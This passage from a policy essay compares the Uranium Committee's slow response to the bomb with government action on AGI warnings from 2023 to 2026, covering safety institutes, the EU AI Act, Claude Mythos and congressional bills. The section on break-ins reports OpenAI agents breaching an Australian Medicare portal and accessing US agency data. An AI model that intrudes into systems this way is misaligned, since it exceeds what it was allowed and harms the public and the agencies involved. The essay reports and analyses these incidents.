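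Delay also means something different when private companies build the technology. Only a government could have paid for the bomb, so there could be no American bomb until Washington decided to fund one. AI companies already have the money, so a slow government delays only its own oversight. But officials today can see much more than Briggs could. Nobody had produced a chain reaction when his committee met, whereas anyone can use a current AI system and governments can test one. That should make the warnings easier to judge, although the companies hold much of the evidence and have far more at stake than a physicist seeking a research contract.

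Ord points out that the world is not on the brink of total war now, whereas it was in 1939. This weakens the hopeful part of the analogy, in which the government makes up for lost time. War made the Manhattan Project's enormous cost much easier to accept, and a shock in peacetime might bring a much smaller response.

AI is also harder to predict than the atomic bomb was. Frisch and Peierls could estimate a bomb's size and power from a few physical quantities, and other physicists could check their arithmetic, but nobody can make or check such an estimate for AGI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told a Senate forum that some experts warn about AGI while others dismiss it, and that policymakers cannot know which group is right. Omaar concluded that policymakers would have to contend with the potential risks anyway.

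The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. In November 1941 the Academy's panel could say only that a bomb needed between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and Roosevelt's government still went ahead. AI researchers can also study weaker systems for signs of what stronger ones will do, whereas the physicists could not test a small bomb first.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that such tests would settle much. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he imagines officials deciding which laboratories may build more powerful systems. One laboratory points out how rarely its model says offensive things. Another has tests showing that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AI systems solve the safety problem themselves. Soares expects officials couldn't tell a real solution from a false one. The people who want to press ahead have money and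 status, and a regulator who doesn't know what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing everyone. He thinks officials could perhaps manage if there were a mature science of how AI systems think, because they could then follow the scientific consensus.

This is the best support for the claim that a weak body cannot judge the warnings it receives, but it also undermines the delay thesis's conclusion that a jolt solves the problem. That conclusion assumes the government lacks only the will to act, but if Soares is right, it also lacks knowledge. A frightening incident could make officials determined to act without making them any better at choosing what to do. In 1941 the MAUD Report gave Bush a specific design and a plan for a plant, as well as a reason to hurry.

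### Warnings that proved false

People remember Einstein's letter because the bomb worked. A fair test of how governments treat warnings must also include warnings that came to nothing, and Szilard's own career includes a partial example. In 1934, five years before he approached Roosevelt, he patented the neutron chain reaction and tried to interest the British authorities in it. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and Szilard did not know which nuclear reaction would work. Wellerstein told Grace that people who took Szilard for a crank were perhaps right, because there was no good reason at the time to think the idea workable. The officials who turned him down had judged the evidence reasonably well, even though he was eventually proved right.

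Governments have also acted quickly on warnings that were wrong. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the American government that it was falling behind in long-range missiles. Intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Sputnik and an expert report had led to the kind of rapid commitment that the Uranium Committee failed to produce, but the threat was mostly imaginary.

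Governments still have good reason to investigate unproven warnings, because investigating a warning costs far less than acting on it. The $140,000 that the physicists wanted in 1940 would have been a small loss if the bomb had turned out to be impossible. The strongest complaint against the committee is that it was slow to find out whether a bomb could be built, and that complaint would be fair even if the answer had been no.

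### Whether the delay was regrettable

Some people who work on AI risk regret the letter more than the delay. Szilard and Einstein believed they were racing Germany, but in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. It would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it required materials and workers that were needed more in arms factories. On this view, the scientists who pressed for an American bomb mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. Similarly, the United States could start a crash programme to build AGI out of fear of a Chinese project, when China may not be racing at all.

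The dates make this less damning for the men of 1939. Germany had started a uranium project before Einstein signed the letter, and its leaders rejected a large one eight months after Roosevelt gave Bush his instructions. Until then, it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. What the scientists did later is easier to fault. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project over it.

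The argument also conflicts with Wellerstein's account. If the letter hardly affected when the bomb arrived, it can't have done much harm, and the blame would fall on the people who lobbied Bush and Conant in 1941. Even without them, Britain had approved its own project, so a delay of ten years seems like an overestimate. But the argument shows that a slow government is not always bad. Someone who wants governments to restrain AI companies and someone who wants them to outrun China could both cite the Uranium Committee in support of nearly opposite policies.

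### Whether AI will produce a shock

Singh thinks AI will never produce a shock like Hiroshima, a single undeniable event that he credits with creating the conditions for arms control. He expects AI to do its damage gradually, as automation erodes jobs, synthetic content makes reliable information harder to find and people rely on machines to reason for them. He expects each step to look like ordinary change, and much of the harm to be permanent by the time it is obvious. If he is right, the delay thesis is too optimistic, because governments that wait for a shock will wait indefinitely.

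Singh's argument is persuasive about the harms he lists, but he leaves out the sudden ones. An epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help, or an attack by an AI system that shut down a power grid, would be as hard to overlook as any other disaster. Singh gives no reason to think such events can't happen, and they are much like the ones Aschenbrenner expects to change minds in Washington.

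Hiroshima is a poor model for how the committee's delay ended, since it came almost four years after Roosevelt's decision. It is more relevant to efforts to restrain nuclear development, though its effect on them was limited. Hatz describes a period between 1944 and 1951 when proposals that would normally have seemed naive were taken seriously, including a plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Covid had a similar aftermath. Governments shut down whole countries within weeks, and Congress spent trillions of dollars, but most governments have since done little to adopt well-known precautions such as better ventilation and large-scale genetic monitoring for new diseases.

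## Government responses to AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

Warnings about AGI reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have now had more than three years to respond, which is longer than Roosevelt took to act on the warnings about uranium.

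According to the delay thesis, governments wait for a shock before they take serious action. Serious action without a shock would therefore count against the thesis. So would a shock followed by no serious action, because it would mean that something besides the lack of a shock was holding governments back. Both tests depend heavily on what counts as serious action. A reasonable standard is that a government can make AI companies do things they would not otherwise do, or spends enough to change what they build. A summit does not meet this standard, and neither does an advisory body with a small budget.

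| | First new body after the March 2023 letter | Time taken | Money | Power over companies | Next step, and what prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute | 7 months | $10 million for 2024 | None | New name and mission in June 2025, after a change of president |
| United Kingdom | Foundation Model Taskforce | 1 month | £100 million to start | None | Became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a planned summit |
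| European Union | AI Office | 10 months | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand information and impose fines | Gained its power to fine in August 2026, on a date set by law |

### The American institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later his administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the agency Briggs directed, which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Roosevelt and Biden turned to the same agency partly because each had a technical question and few agencies that could make measurements.

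Like the Uranium Committee, the institute also had little money and no authority to commit the government to anything. It could test a model only if the company agreed. Biden's order went further by directing the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from developers of the most powerful models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this scheme was meant to reveal the kinds of risk that alarmed the next administration in 2026. The scheme had ended by then because President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 as an obstacle to American leadership in AI.

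In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The change resulted from an election, not from new evidence about AI. Briggs's uranium committee moved slowly, but nobody in Washington campaigned against it, and no incoming president undid its work. The American government acted a little on AI and then partly reversed itself, which doesn't fit the delay thesis's pattern of a government that waits and then acts.

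CAISI still kept testing models. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to examine leading laboratories' models before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) doubt that it has the resources to review every model in time, since companies had recently released six in three months.

### Action without a shock

Britain responded fastest. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. The taskforce was at first also meant to help British industry benefit from the technology, but it soon concentrated on safety. In November, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and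 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Britain put money and staff into understanding the warnings within months of hearing them, without waiting for a major AI incident. Critics of Lyman Briggs, the Uranium Committee's chairman, wish he had done the same. But Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on companies' consent for access to their models. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Britain still has no such law.

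On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point, after which it would improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham, like Sunak, was responding mainly to a forecast. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Three years after Bletchley, Britain had a respected body of experts and was again proposing a declaration. It had responded to the warning with research and diplomacy, but had put off constraints on companies.

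The European Union is the better counterexample because its AI Act is binding and the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law came into force on 1 August 2024. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

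A defender of the delay thesis could reply that the original proposal for the EU AI Act had little to do with AGI. It covered uses such as software that screens job applicants, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. That is true, but ChatGPT was a popular product, not a disaster. If its success counts as a shock, so would almost any news about AI, and the thesis would no longer predict much.

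The second reply is that the EU's AI Act arrived slowly and its deadlines have already begun to slip. Regulators could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until more than five years after the law was proposed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. The technical standards were late, and European companies were complaining about the burden. However, the proposal did not postpone the duties most relevant to AGI.

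California also has a binding law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI in 2024 but signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state carries out the law to affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

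Two governments have imposed legal duties on the leading companies without a shock to prompt them. Neither law limits how capable a model may become or requires permission to release one, so someone who thinks AGI might be catastrophic could fairly call both weak. But they go further than one would expect from the delay thesis.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The American federal government fits the thesis better, at least at first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software. Officials learned what a model could do before criminals had the chance to use one in an attack, so the announcement was partly a shock and partly a persuasive report.

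Mythos changed minds in an administration that had spent a year dismissing warnings about AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a large role in AI policy after Mythos, and that a faction around him took the danger seriously. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April. By May the White House had drafted an executive order that would let companies volunteer their most powerful models for government testing before release.

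Trump was to sign it on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called that morning to relay industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

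Twelve days later he signed a version of the order anyway. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order also rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

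Trump did not name Mythos in the order, which refers only to "new national security considerations", but the connection is fairly clear. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Mythos partly inspired the version he shelved, and a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites the ability of AI models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. An alarming event therefore led to government action within about two months, but the order made participation voluntary.

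On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. According to Just Security, the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risk. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

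This was serious action, since the government had shut down a commercial product used by millions of people, but it lasted eighteen days and left no rule in place. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a government with no settled process would eventually regulate in a panic, and the Commerce Department proved them right in under three weeks. The episode also supports Soares's doubts about what officials know, since Commerce had only a report of a flaw and a legal power designed for something else.

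The government set up a process for vetting AI models over the summer, but the public cannot judge it. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see how it works.

### The break-ins by AI agents

The second candidate for a shock involved an actual intrusion. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November *Information Age*, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI as a result. This response was explicitly linked to the breach, but the government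 was still planning it in early December.

The three months of silence matter for the delay thesis because a government may not learn of an AI shock until a company discloses it. Everyone learns of a bombing on the day it happens, but a company may be the only one that knows what its AI agent did. The laws in Europe and California that require companies to report incidents could therefore help governments learn of later shocks sooner.

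In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the leaders of the Senate to call for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The coalition cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers.

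Trump responded on 29 September with another executive order and an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

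Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is far more senior than Briggs's committee and has worked faster. By mid-October it had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That demand suggests officials were thinking about the break-ins, whatever reason they gave for the accord.

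On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and standards for controlling AI systems and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though breaking its promise to the president may be risky after the events of June.

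### The bills in Congress

Congress had bills before the break-ins became widely known. On 23 July Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said he introduced it because AI was advancing rapidly and the law had to keep up. The sponsors also wanted to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards.

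By mid-September senators of both parties were alarmed. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes this as an unusual show of unity. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to propose a "kill switch". None of the three bills had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blames a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

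The proposals then grew stronger. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills they considered serious in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, although avoiding a patchwork of state laws had been one of the FRONTIER Act's original aims.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan now leads without Obernolte's formal support, relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
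- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and could insist on enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

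None of these is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main provisions would begin in the summer of 2028, more than five years after the open letter of March 2023. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after passage.

So far the United States has had a shock without serious and lasting action, which is the second result that counts against the thesis. That could change, because only three months passed between the September disclosures and the December bills, about as long as Bush took to bring the British findings to Roosevelt, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. The break-ins may also have been too small to count as a shock. But the thesis is not much use for forecasting if nobody can tell which events are large enough until a government has responded.

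### Whether a warning event would persuade anyone

Some people doubt that an alarming event would settle the argument about AI, because the public and experts are already divided and each side would take the event as confirmation of its view. People who expected disaster would see the start of one, while others would see a careless company, a misconfigured test or a publicity campaign.

The reaction to Mythos followed this pattern. After the export order in June, the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the government's intervention on the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Months earlier, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. When Trump abandoned the May order, one person told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic sells the models it warns about. Officials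 therefore have to separate evidence from interests, as Bush did.

The incidents of 2026 had few visible victims, which made them easier to explain away. The Australian prime minister could condemn the Medicare breach and call its effects minor in the same week, and voters could reasonably remember either judgement.

Yet opinion shifted, and not along party lines. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to make testing compulsory. A poll that the newsletter Transformer published in December found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. The harder division was inside the government, between officials who wanted a settled process and those who thought any process would make the United States lose its lead over China. Another incident would strengthen the first group's case, but it would not address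 the second group's concern, because they can accept that AI is dangerous and still fear that China will build it first.
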